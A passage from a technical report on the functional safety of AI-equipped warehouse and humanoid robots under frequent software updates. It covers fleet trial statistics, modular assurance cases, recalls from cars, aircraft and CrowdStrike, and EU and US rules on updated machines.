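Makers often send a new version to a few machines first. Suppose 50 robots run it for 200 hours each without a dangerous failure of the stop. By the 3/*p* rule, these 10,000 hours give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That bound is 300 times the upper limit for PL d and too high even for PL a.

The next table compares what this trial would detect with what would happen if 10,000 robots then ran the same version for 16 hours a day.

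| True rate of dangerous failures per hour | Chance that the trial has at least one | Failures per day across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | over 99.9% | 160 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 63% | 16 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 1.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.16 |

A fault that disables the stop once in 100,000 hours would go undetected in nine trials out of ten, and would then cause more than one failure a day across the fleet. Every robot would have the same fault, so if a particular date triggered it, the stop could fail on all of them within minutes. At 16 hours a day, the trial lasts only 12.5 days, so it could also miss a fault that takes a month of continuous use to appear.

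Another 200 hours on 500 robots, then 200 more on 5,000, would bring the total to 1.11 million hours, enough to bound the rate at about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. But the three stages would take more than five weeks, so with monthly releases the next model would arrive before the trial of the last one had ended.

Counting decisions instead of hours can make the stop seem more reliable than the trial shows. On the cheaper robot, the stop program makes 360,000 decisions an hour, or 3.6 billion during the trial. If none is late, the probability of a late decision would seem to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With one demand per hour, the stop would then seem to fail less than once in a billion hours.

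This calculation assumes that late decisions are no more likely when someone is in the protective field. But a person in front of the robot also gives the vision model more to process, which may slow the stop program when it has to act. So only decisions made during real demands count fully as evidence. At one demand per hour, the trial includes only 10,000 such decisions, and the bound is again about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

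Logging is still worthwhile because it can reveal a problem before anything fails. If the slowest decision rises from 6 to 9 milliseconds on the first 50 robots, the maker can halt the release without waiting for a decision to exceed 10 milliseconds. Limiting how many robots switch over each day also gives the maker time to react, though it delays security fixes.

### Modular assurance cases and hidden assumptions

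An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In a modular case, each part of the system has its own argument, which relies on the other parts only through their stated guarantees. For the example robot, one module could contain the argument that the robot stops within 0.8 metres as long as the AI side stays within the listed limits. A second module would contain the argument that the AI side stays within them. A new model would then need new evidence only in the second module.

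Aircraft makers also want to limit repeated work. *Reducing Certification Granularity to Increase Adaptability of Avionics Software* (Rayrole, Faura and Gatti, 2017) explains that engineers have to repeat most certification procedures each time they modify avionics software. It proposes a framework that isolates one piece of an application so that engineers can modify and recertify that piece alone.

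*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes how fixed interfaces in automated driving let engineers update one service without securing the whole system again. This requires the service to meet its specification. That is hard for learned perception, since nobody can fully specify what a person looks like in a camera image. The AI module's guarantees should therefore cover things the maker can enforce, such as memory and power use, rather than how well the model recognizes people.

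The main objection to modular cases is that one module can rely on an unstated assumption about another. Suppose engineers measured the 0.8-metre stopping distance on a dry floor, when no route crossed a wet one. A new planner then finds a shortcut through a loading bay where rain blows in. If the wet floor reduces the robot's deceleration from 1.73 to 1.2 metres per second squared, the robot needs about 1.09 metres to stop. Both modules still meet their written guarantees, but the combined argument is wrong.

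Modules that depend on each other make this problem worse. Ullrich and colleagues warn that modular safeguarding reaches its limits in such cases, because circular reasoning can lead to undesirable behaviour even when every value passed between modules is permissible. For example, the safety controller reports frequent stops in one aisle, so the planner sends all the robots through another. The robots then cause stops there, and the planner sends them back. Every message is valid, yet the robots keep moving towards the busiest aisle, even if the controller and planner run on separate hardware.

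One solution is to turn assumptions into enforced limits. If the safety controller limits the speed, the stop module no longer depends on the planner to drive slowly. This is the most reliable approach for assumptions that engineers have identified, but it doesn't cover conditions that nobody considered, such as a wet floor.

A second reply is to search for mistakes in the argument more systematically. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed. It adds explicit counterarguments, called defeaters, which developers must either refute or accept as remaining risks. An example would be "The planner may choose a route with a slippery floor." The method also supports continuous assurance, in which developers update the case as the product changes.

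Chen and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 lacks a standard way to break down an argument so that it covers all relevant concerns. They propose examining each development phase under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under environment, a reviewer might think of the wet floor. They also note that maintaining a case by hand is slow and prone to inconsistencies. Automation would help with monthly releases, but a program that refreshes the timing results every month will not detect that the case omits floor conditions.

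A third reply is to monitor the guarantee directly. The safety controller can measure the stopping distance at every protective stop, so the check doesn't depend on what the engineers assumed about the floor. If the distance rises from 0.8 to 1.09 metres in the loading bay, the robot still stops within its 1.2-metre field when the person is standing still. The maker can then lower the speed limit there before a wetter floor or a worn brake adds the remaining 11 centimetres.

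## Recalls and incidents involving updates and broken separation

Recalls and accident investigations can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. The best-documented cases of harmful updates and broken separation come from cars, aircraft and office computers. Only one, a 2021 Tesla recall, clearly involves a neural network. Much of the evidence on cars comes from recall reports that manufacturers file with the US road safety agency. These reports give precise dates and numbers but often only a sentence or two on the cause.

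### From the radio to the brakes

In July 2015, a magazine described how researchers had remotely affected the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition of a Fiat Chrysler vehicle. They got in through the entertainment unit, which had a mobile connection. The unit was separate from the controllers that operate the vehicle, but a network linked them. The manufacturer, FCA US (2015), reported that the unit accepted commands from unauthenticated sources.

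The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017). The mobile network provider closed the long-range route within days. Fiat Chrysler offered owners new software on a USB drive or at a dealer, but did not concede that the weakness was a defect in the legal sense. Investigators reviewed 30 complaints and confirmed hacking in none of them, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016).

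An outside tester had found the weakness in January 2014, and some of the vehicles had been in use for up to three years by the time of the recall. FCA US knew of no attack outside research during that time, so more than a million vehicles built up a clean record even though their separation could be breached. If a robot maker's partition has never failed in the field, the reason may be that nothing there has tested it yet.

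The same supplier sold similar entertainment units to other carmakers. Fortune (2016) quotes the regulators' finding that Audi and Bentley used "partitioned communication domains" along with several layers of security, and reports that the hack affected only Fiat Chrysler. This is some evidence that partitions help, although the other security measures may also have contributed.

### An update that reset another processor

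In October 2025, owners of Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids began reporting that their cars were losing drive power. Fiat Chrysler had sent an over-the-air update to the telematics box, which handles the car's outside communication. After the update, the box could communicate incompletely with the separate hybrid control processor, which could then reset while the car was moving.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 vehicles. By 14 October, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints, though Fiat Chrysler's earliest records of possible cases dated only from 10 October. The company knew of no accidents or injuries. It prevented further power losses by changing a policy on its servers while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

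Separate hardware didn't help here because the hybrid processor could not handle an incomplete exchange. NHTSA (2025) described a related fault that could occur without an update on about 91,787 Jeep Grand Cherokee hybrids. An overloaded battery controller could reset, and the hybrid processor sometimes misinterpreted the controller's signal and cut the drive power.

On the pallet robot, losing drive power is the safe state, so the same fault would cause a nuisance stop. A reset would be dangerous if the safety controller restarted with the scanner still muted. The maker should therefore test the safety controller with incomplete messages, including some that the current AI software never produces, and check what happens after a reset.

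### Faulty updates to safety software

Partitioning cannot protect a safety function from an update to that function. In 2025, Volvo recalled 11,469 hybrid and electric cars that could lose all braking while going downhill. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) traces the fault to brake-control software that Volvo released on 25 April. NHTSA knew of one serious incident, which was recorded on video.

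Volvo could send the repair over the air, but about 1,000 of the cars still lacked it on 15 July, nearly five weeks after the recall began. Until then, Volvo advised owners not to drive and to turn off regenerative braking. A robot maker could avoid relying on customers to follow such advice by having the safety controller block movement until a corrected version is installed.

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots, in an incident that involved both a software change and a random disturbance. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports ten injuries. Airbus's analysis indicated that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. About 6,000 aircraft needed changes, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*.

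The European aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), describes the problem as a susceptibility introduced by a software update. Airlines had to replace version L104 of the computer with L103+, in effect going back to earlier software. The link to the JetBlue flight is less certain, because EASA's current directive (2026) still cites a preliminary assessment in which the computer's malfunction was only a possible contributing factor.

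Radiation can change a bit in a computer's memory whichever software version is running. The older version presumably tolerated such errors better. Ordinary regression tests could miss this difference because they give both versions correct data. So whenever the robot's maker changes the stop program, the tests should include deliberately corrupted scanner readings and settings.

### A data file that crashed the kernel

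On 19 July 2024, more than 8 million Windows computers began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Their CrowdStrike security program had just received a new file, which the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) calls a "content configuration update". The file contained data for the program to interpret, and the program itself had not changed.

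The boundary between data and code failed in three steps:

1. The new file referred to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, a mismatch that The Hacker News (2024) describes as the most prominent of several shortcomings.
2. When the program looked for the missing input, it read memory beyond the end of its list.
3. This happened inside the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole computer, as CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* explains.

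CrowdStrike added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). About 99% of the affected program's installations were back online by 29 July.

A model file is also data that another program interprets. Suppose a new vision model for the example robot distinguishes 21 kinds of object, but the runtime has room for only 20. If the runtime doesn't check the number, it might crash the AI computer. The safe stop would still work on a robot with a separate safety controller, and on the cheaper robot if the runtime and the GPU driver run in their own virtual machine.

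The maker should therefore test a release even if it contains only parameters. A short trial on a few robots would be enough to reveal a fault this severe.

### Neural networks and emergency braking

The Tesla case comes closest to the robot maker's situation. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a release over the air to cars in a limited trial of its Full Self-Driving software. The company described the resulting fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021):

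1. In certain standby modes, one of the car's two on-board chips goes to sleep.
2. When the car woke up, the new release could disrupt communication between the chips.
3. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently.
4. They could report negative velocities for other vehicles, presumably making those vehicles seem to approach when they were not.
5. The car gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason.

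The recall covered 11,704 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, although sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Customers started reporting the problem the morning after the release. Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it, returned others to an older version, and switched off collision warnings and emergency braking on affected cars. It issued a corrected release on 25 October, and four days later all but 17 cars had it. Fiat Chrysler's 2015 repair, which relied on USB drives and dealers, had reached only about 75% of vehicles by the first quarter of 2016, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

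The fault was in the software around the networks, and Tesla did not blame their trained parameters. A test of the networks on recorded video might therefore well have missed the fault. The partition argument would not have applied either, because emergency braking depended on the networks' output.

Tesla responded to false braking by disabling a safety function on affected cars until the repair arrived. If the example robot's cameras can also request stops, the maker should be able to switch off those requests remotely while the scanner keeps working. A single switch for both would create a hazard by disabling the scanner whenever the maker turned off false stops from the cameras.

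The limited trial also worked well, but the fault was easy to find because drivers notice at once when a car brakes for no reason. If the release had instead prevented necessary braking, the first report might have been of a crash.

### A prediction that changed a decision

In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began to pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

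NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers Waymo vehicles that could illegally pass school buses, lists 3,067 vehicles, 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo deployed a repair between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the repair.

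Waymo did not state in the recall report whether the prediction method was learned, though it probably was. The company pointed out that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions worked throughout. A robot maker could say the same after a new route planner raised the demand rate on the safe stop. The older feature also relied on an assumption about the predictions, which the new release broke without changing the feature.

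Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned weaknesses that the company did not attribute to a particular update:

- Cars sometimes slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In the incident that prompted it, an empty car had detected the water and driven on at reduced speed.
- Cars sometimes entered construction zones on freeways, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes. That recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Some cars failed to recognize the zone, and some gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

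In both cases, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive before it had new software ready. After the flood incident, it did so the same day. Makers of warehouse robots could likewise close an aisle or loading bay to their robots, as long as the safety controller does not depend on the closure to prevent a collision.

### A dispute over a humanoid's emergency stop

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in a federal court in California, according to OODA Loop. His lawsuit raises the question of whether a reliable emergency stop exists at all.

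According to the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint, Gruendel alleges that Figure AI removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons and dismissed him on 2 September 2025, days after he gave detailed written warnings. Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency-stop system. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists the removal or downgrading of an emergency-stop certification among the claims. KMJournal reports that Figure AI told CNBC it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the allegations were false.

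These are allegations, and they do not involve an over-the-air update. They matter here because the argument for partitioning depends on engineers having already checked the stop. If they have not, even a perfect partition would only preserve a stop of unknown reliability.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Boundary | How it failed | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler radio, 2015 | Physical, with a shared network | Interference: outside commands reached vehicle controls | None reported |
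| Tesla braking, 2021 | None between the networks and braking | Interface: an update disrupted the link between two chips | Yes |
| CrowdStrike file, 2024 | Logical, between data and code | Interference: a data update led to a faulty memory access | None reported |
| Volvo brakes, 2025 | None between the update and the brakes | Update path: new brake software was faulty | None reported |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Logical, between functions of one driving system | Interface: new predictions led to a wrong decision | Probably |
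| Jeep Wrangler 4xe, 2025 | Physical, between two processors | Interface: an update left communication incomplete | None reported |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | None between the update and flight control | Update path: new software was more vulnerable to corrupted data | None reported |

In these cases, no new model slowed down or corrupted a separate safety function on shared hardware, which is the failure that memory budgets and timing tests are meant to prevent. Such failures may be rare, but it may also be that few machines yet combine a safe stop and a large model on one computer. A stop that came 50 milliseconds late might also never appear in an incident report.

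The table also cannot show whether physical or logical separation is safer. Cars contain many separate controllers, so failures between them will appear often in car recalls even if each connection is very reliable. A fair comparison would need the number of machines of each design and how long they had been in use.

### Limits of field records

Publicity strongly affects what people report. According to NHTSA, investigators examined 30 complaints and field reports after the 2015 Jeep hack, and 26 of them arrived after the magazine article about it. Most concerned systems such as the radio or air conditioning. A well-known fault attracts unrelated reports, and an unexplained fault may go unreported if nobody has read about it.

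Successful updates rarely leave a public record. The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) gives a rough count of factory robots, but not how many receive remote updates or how often. Without those figures, seven bad cases could come from a thousand releases or from a million.

Even a maker with complete records can easily overestimate how safe its releases are if it counts each installation as a separate trial. A systematic fault can affect every robot that installs a release, so a maker that sends 12 releases in a year to 10,000 robots has made only 12 trials. If it learns of no dangerous fault, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 22% of releases are harmful, because at that rate 12 harmless releases in a row would still have a 5% chance (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Counting all 120,000 installations separately would wrongly suggest,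 with the same confidence, that at most about one installation in 40,000 is harmful. If the maker learned of only half the harmful releases, the true share of harmful releases could be as high as 44%.

Detection also depends on who operates the machines. Waymo owns its cars and found the first school-bus event through its own monitoring, without a citation or a complaint. A robot maker's customers may restart a robot after a strange stop without reporting it.

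Losing power endangers a car on a motorway but leaves a pallet robot safe. An aircraft has to keep flying through a computer fault, so the A320 is a better comparison for a balancing humanoid than for the pallet robot. The computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike incident had no separate safety controller, so their crashes can't be used to estimate how often a certified stop would fail. They do show how fast one faulty file can spread, and the same could happen in a fleet of robots that all install the same model overnight.

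## Outside assessment and the law on updated machines

Incident records only build up once machines are in use. An outside assessor can examine a partition before then, and EU law requires this for some safety functions. However, the assessor's conclusion applies to the version examined, and the example robot's maker replaces part of the software every month.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a safety controller or an operating system typically names the product, its version, the standards the assessor applied and the highest safety level the product can support. It also refers to a safety manual that lists conditions users must meet. If a robot maker installs another version or ignores a condition, the maker can no longer use the certificate to argue that the robot is safe, even if the product works just as well.

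Pilz's PNOZmulti 2, for example, is a certified safety controller that machine builders can configure for functions up to PL e. According to Pilz's manual, the level of a complete safety function may differ from the levels of its units. If the example robot combined this controller with a PL d scanner, its stop could reach at most PL d. Pilz also instructs users to check the safety devices after loading a new configuration. This check is required after adding a muting rule to the controller but not after updating the speech model.

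The builder also has to show that the certified parts work together. Suppose the scanner takes 80 milliseconds to respond, the controller 30 and the contactors 20. Each part meets its own specification, but the total is 130 milliseconds. If the designers allowed 100, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 4.5 centimetres further than planned.

On the cheaper robot with one computer, the maker could separate the stop program from Linux with QNX Hypervisor for Safety, which TÜV Rheinland has certified for SIL 3. The maker would not have to examine the hypervisor's own code, but would still have to show that:

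- the installed version and the processor match the certificate;
- the memory map gives Linux no access to the stop program's data;
- the IOMMU confines the GPU to the Linux side's memory;
- the stop program meets its deadline while the vision model runs at full load;
- the contactors open if the hypervisor halts or restarts.

Updating the vision model doesn't invalidate the hypervisor's certificate, but it may change the timing. A new version of the hypervisor needs its own certificate or an extension of the old one.

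### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, new machines sold in the EU must comply with the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organization. The date applies to each robot, so one first sold in February 2027 must comply even if the maker has built the same design for years. Robots sold earlier can stay on the market.

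For most machines, the maker carries out the assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. For some listed categories, the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organization that an EU country has authorized to assess products.

Under the European Union's definition, software can itself be a safety component if it is intended to fulfil a safety function, is sold independently, and would endanger people if it failed. The machine must also be able to run without it or with an ordinary substitute. A stop program that a supplier sells to several robot makers could fit this definition. If a robot maker writes the program only for its own robots, it falls outside the definition, and the maker assesses it as part of the robot.

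Several requirements concern updates directly. A machine must:

- protect the software and data that are critical for its compliance against accidental or intentional corruption;
- show at any time which software it needs to operate safely;
- collect evidence of every change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not;
- keep a log of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload.

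Logical separation makes the list of critical software longer. With a separate safety controller, the list includes the controller's program and the scanner's settings. On the shared computer, it also includes the hypervisor and its memory map. If the maker updated the hypervisor every month, the log would have to cover 60 versions at a time. The duty to collect evidence of changes also covers software that isn't safety-related, so both robots have to record the installation of a new speech model.

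The European Union also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command. These requirements specify results rather than a method, so the maker can use either kind of separation.

An official guide and a standard will give more detail on the regulation's corruption and cybersecurity requirements. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from a seller of CE-marking software, an EU expert group approved the official guide's chapter on these requirements on 5 November 2026. The official guide will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions also reports that the standard, EN 50742, has reached its final draft.

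### Planned updates and substantial modifications

A "substantial modification" makes whoever carries it out responsible for the machine as its manufacturer, including for a new conformity assessment. The European Union defines it by four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has been sold or first used.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
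3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for its stability or mechanical strength.

A maker's planned monthly update is therefore not normally a substantial modification, but the maker's original risk assessment should address the software updates the maker foresees. The definition does not specify how detailed the plan has to be. A plan consisting only of "We will improve the models" would cover almost any release, but an assessor could not use it to judge risk. If the plan limits power, memory accesses, speed and permitted messages, someone can check whether a particular release stays within those limits.

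Even an unplanned and dangerous update may not meet the fourth condition. Suppose a release accidentally raises the empty robot's top speed to 2.0 metres per second, too fast for it to stop within its protective field. If restoring the old speed limit solves the problem, the robot needs no new protective device, so the update is arguably not a substantial modification.

Calling an update "planned" or "not substantial" avoids a new assessment, but the maker still cannot leave the robot as it is. Manufacturers who have reason to believe that a machine does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities if it endangers people.

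Customers and distributors can also become manufacturers. A warehouse owner who loads a different vision model has made a change the original manufacturer did not plan, so whether the owner becomes a manufacturer depends on the other conditions. The threshold is lower for a distributor, who takes on the manufacturer's duties after any modification that might affect compliance.

### The dispute over "self-evolving" systems

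The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Union does not define "self-evolving". Lawyers and engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the rule would cover the example robot if a camera detector triggered its stop and the detector's parameters stayed fixed until the maker sent new ones.

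On the narrow reading, a model evolves only if it can learn during use. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, support this reading by excluding software "incapable of learning or evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that most machine-learning models have fixed parameters once deployed, so the narrow reading would exempt most of them.

Intertek nevertheless concludes that the Regulation takes a "capability-based" approach that does not depend solely on when learning takes place. The recitals support this reading because they justify outside assessment by the systems' data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen neural network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. The exclusion also refers to software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which poorly describes a trained detector.

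The narrow reading fits the word "evolving" better, but the stated reasons for the rule support the broad one. Monthly updates do not show which reading is correct. A maker who retrains the detector on recordings from its robots changes the robots' behaviour through experience, much as continuous learning would. But the maker can test each version before release, which is impossible when a robot changes its own parameters in the warehouse.

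The official guide has not resolved the dispute. IBF Solutions reports that the drafting group had not fully approved its text on AI-supported safety functions by October 2026.

How much the dispute matters depends on who sells the detector:

| Who supplies the detector | If it is self-evolving | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells it separately | A notified body assesses it | A notified body assesses it, unless it follows harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements |
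| The robot's maker builds it in | A notified body assesses that system | The maker assesses it |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially listed as a way to meet a law's requirements. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision on standards for the new Regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). Until standards for learned detectors are on that list, a separately sold detector probably needs outside assessment on either reading. The dispute therefore matters most for makers who train their own detectors and build them into their machines.

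If those makers choose type examination, the notified body examines a particular design and must also approve later changes that may affect compliance. With monthly models, that could mean 12 approvals a year. They can instead choose full quality assurance, in which the notified body assesses and monitors the maker's quality system. This suits frequent releases better, but the assessor may examine each model less closely.

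### Three updates to the example robot

Suppose the maker planned all three of the following updates. Then none of them is a substantial modification, but they have different consequences under the other rules.

| Update | Separate safety controller | Shared computer |
|---|---|---|
| New speech model | Record the change | The same, with evidence that the partition still holds |
| New perception model that alters protective fields | Assess the model as part of the safety function; use a notified body if it is self-evolving | The same, with evidence that the partition still holds |
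| New hypervisor | Record the change | Protect it as critical software, log its version and renew the safety evidence |

The speech model has no safety function as long as it handles only ordinary commands, so an update to it doesn't need outside approval. The maker does have to record the change and make sure the robot still complies. The need for approval would be less clear if the new model could also restart the robot after a protective stop.

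**The perception model** is different because it alters a setting of the safe stop. Suppose it mistakes an open area for a narrow aisle and shortens the protective field from 1.2 to 0.6 metres. The empty robot needs 0.8 metres to stop, so it hits someone standing at the edge of the shortened field. European Union law forbids a machine from changing its own settings if the changes could lead to hazardous situations. This applies even if the maker planned the update and the model is not self-evolving. If the safety controller uses a marker reader to confirm each request and limits the speed, the model can only request a shorter field. The maker then has a much better case that the safety function lies in the controller.

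**The hypervisor** shows a weakness in relying on mandatory assessment. A faulty version could disable the stop on the shared computer, but the robot is not on the list of products that need a notified body, because its stop program is conventional software that the maker built into its own machine. The maker can therefore replace the hypervisor after its own assessment, without outside review. A voluntary certificate is stricter here because it applies only to the version it names. A customer who wants outside assurance would have to require certification in the purchase contract.

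### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies some AI systems in products as high-risk and sets requirements for them, such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Machinery was originally in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which lists product laws that apply alongside these requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved it to Section B. Most of the Act's high-risk rules therefore no longer apply directly to AI in machines.

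The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, makers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that their high-risk AI meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Industry argues that one machine should not need two assessments. EUROGIP explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. How well this works will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

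Double assessment may have been less of a problem than this suggests. In the same amending law, the European Union notes that the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, and that it lets makers combine their risk and quality management. But a robot maker would still have had to follow two sets of requirements, so putting them in one law should save some work.

Trade unions argue that workers face a gap in protection until 2028. More than 18 months will pass between 20 January 2027 and the deadline for the delegated acts, enough time for 18 new models if one is released each month. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply throughout, as will outside assessment for self-evolving safety functions. The missing rules are specific to AI, including requirements for training data and for reporting serious incidents. Incident reports would be particularly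 useful because few updates to robots leave a public record.

The same amending law postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products from August 2027 to August 2028, so moving machinery to Section B did not by itself cause the delay for machinery. But if machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to it automatically in August 2028. Now, if the Commission misses its deadline or Parliament blocks the delegated acts, machines will have no equivalent requirements.

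It is also uncertain which parts of a robot the new rules will cover. The European Union narrowed what counts as a safety function under the AI Act, excluding systems meant only for purposes such as assisting users or optimizing performance. This probably excludes a voice assistant that answers questions about stock. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, so the rules could cover a route planner that sends the robot into crowded aisles.

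The dispute over frozen models could also affect which AI counts as high-risk. Under the AI Act's original text, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", a robot maker's own frozen detector might therefore avoid both outside assessment and the later AI requirements.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

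The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements, including connected robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when most other duties apply, they must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years, or longer if users can expect to keep the product longer.

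These duties make it harder to protect a partition by leaving its software unchanged. If someone finds a serious flaw in the cheaper robot's hypervisor, the maker has to repair it promptly. The repair changes software that the stop depends on, so the maker then has to renew the timing and separation evidence quickly too. With a separate safety controller, the maker can repair the AI computer's hypervisor without changing the stop.

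Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also deliver security updates separately from new functions. A security fix for the camera driver would then not have to wait for the next vision model, and the manufacturer would have fewer changes to analyse at once. The Act generally favours automatic security updates, but its recitals make an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. A warehouse robot could therefore wait until it is parked to install an update.

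The Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap. In *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) explain that the Machinery Regulation requires protection against corruption from the design stage onwards. They also report that about 40 proposals for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act were due for a vote in 2025 alone. A security certificate under a recognized EU scheme can count towards the Machinery Regulation's corruption requirements, but it does not show that a robot stops in time.

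### Workplace and consumer robots in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the CE marking for machinery, and OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognized serious hazards, and they often rely on voluntary standards such as R15.08 for industrial mobile robots. OSHA's rules for powered industrial trucks require the manufacturer's written approval before a customer makes changes that affect safe operation. If the pallet robot counts as such a truck, this requirement would restrict a warehouse owner who wants to load a different vision model, but not the maker's own monthly updates.

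The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates consumer robots but does not generally approve products before sale. A company must report within 24 hours once it has information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. A maker could therefore send a person detector based on machine learning to household robots without prior federal approval, and would have to report a dangerous fault only after learning of it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, as appliances with Wi-Fi do. A notified body might therefore not have to assess the same detector in Europe either.
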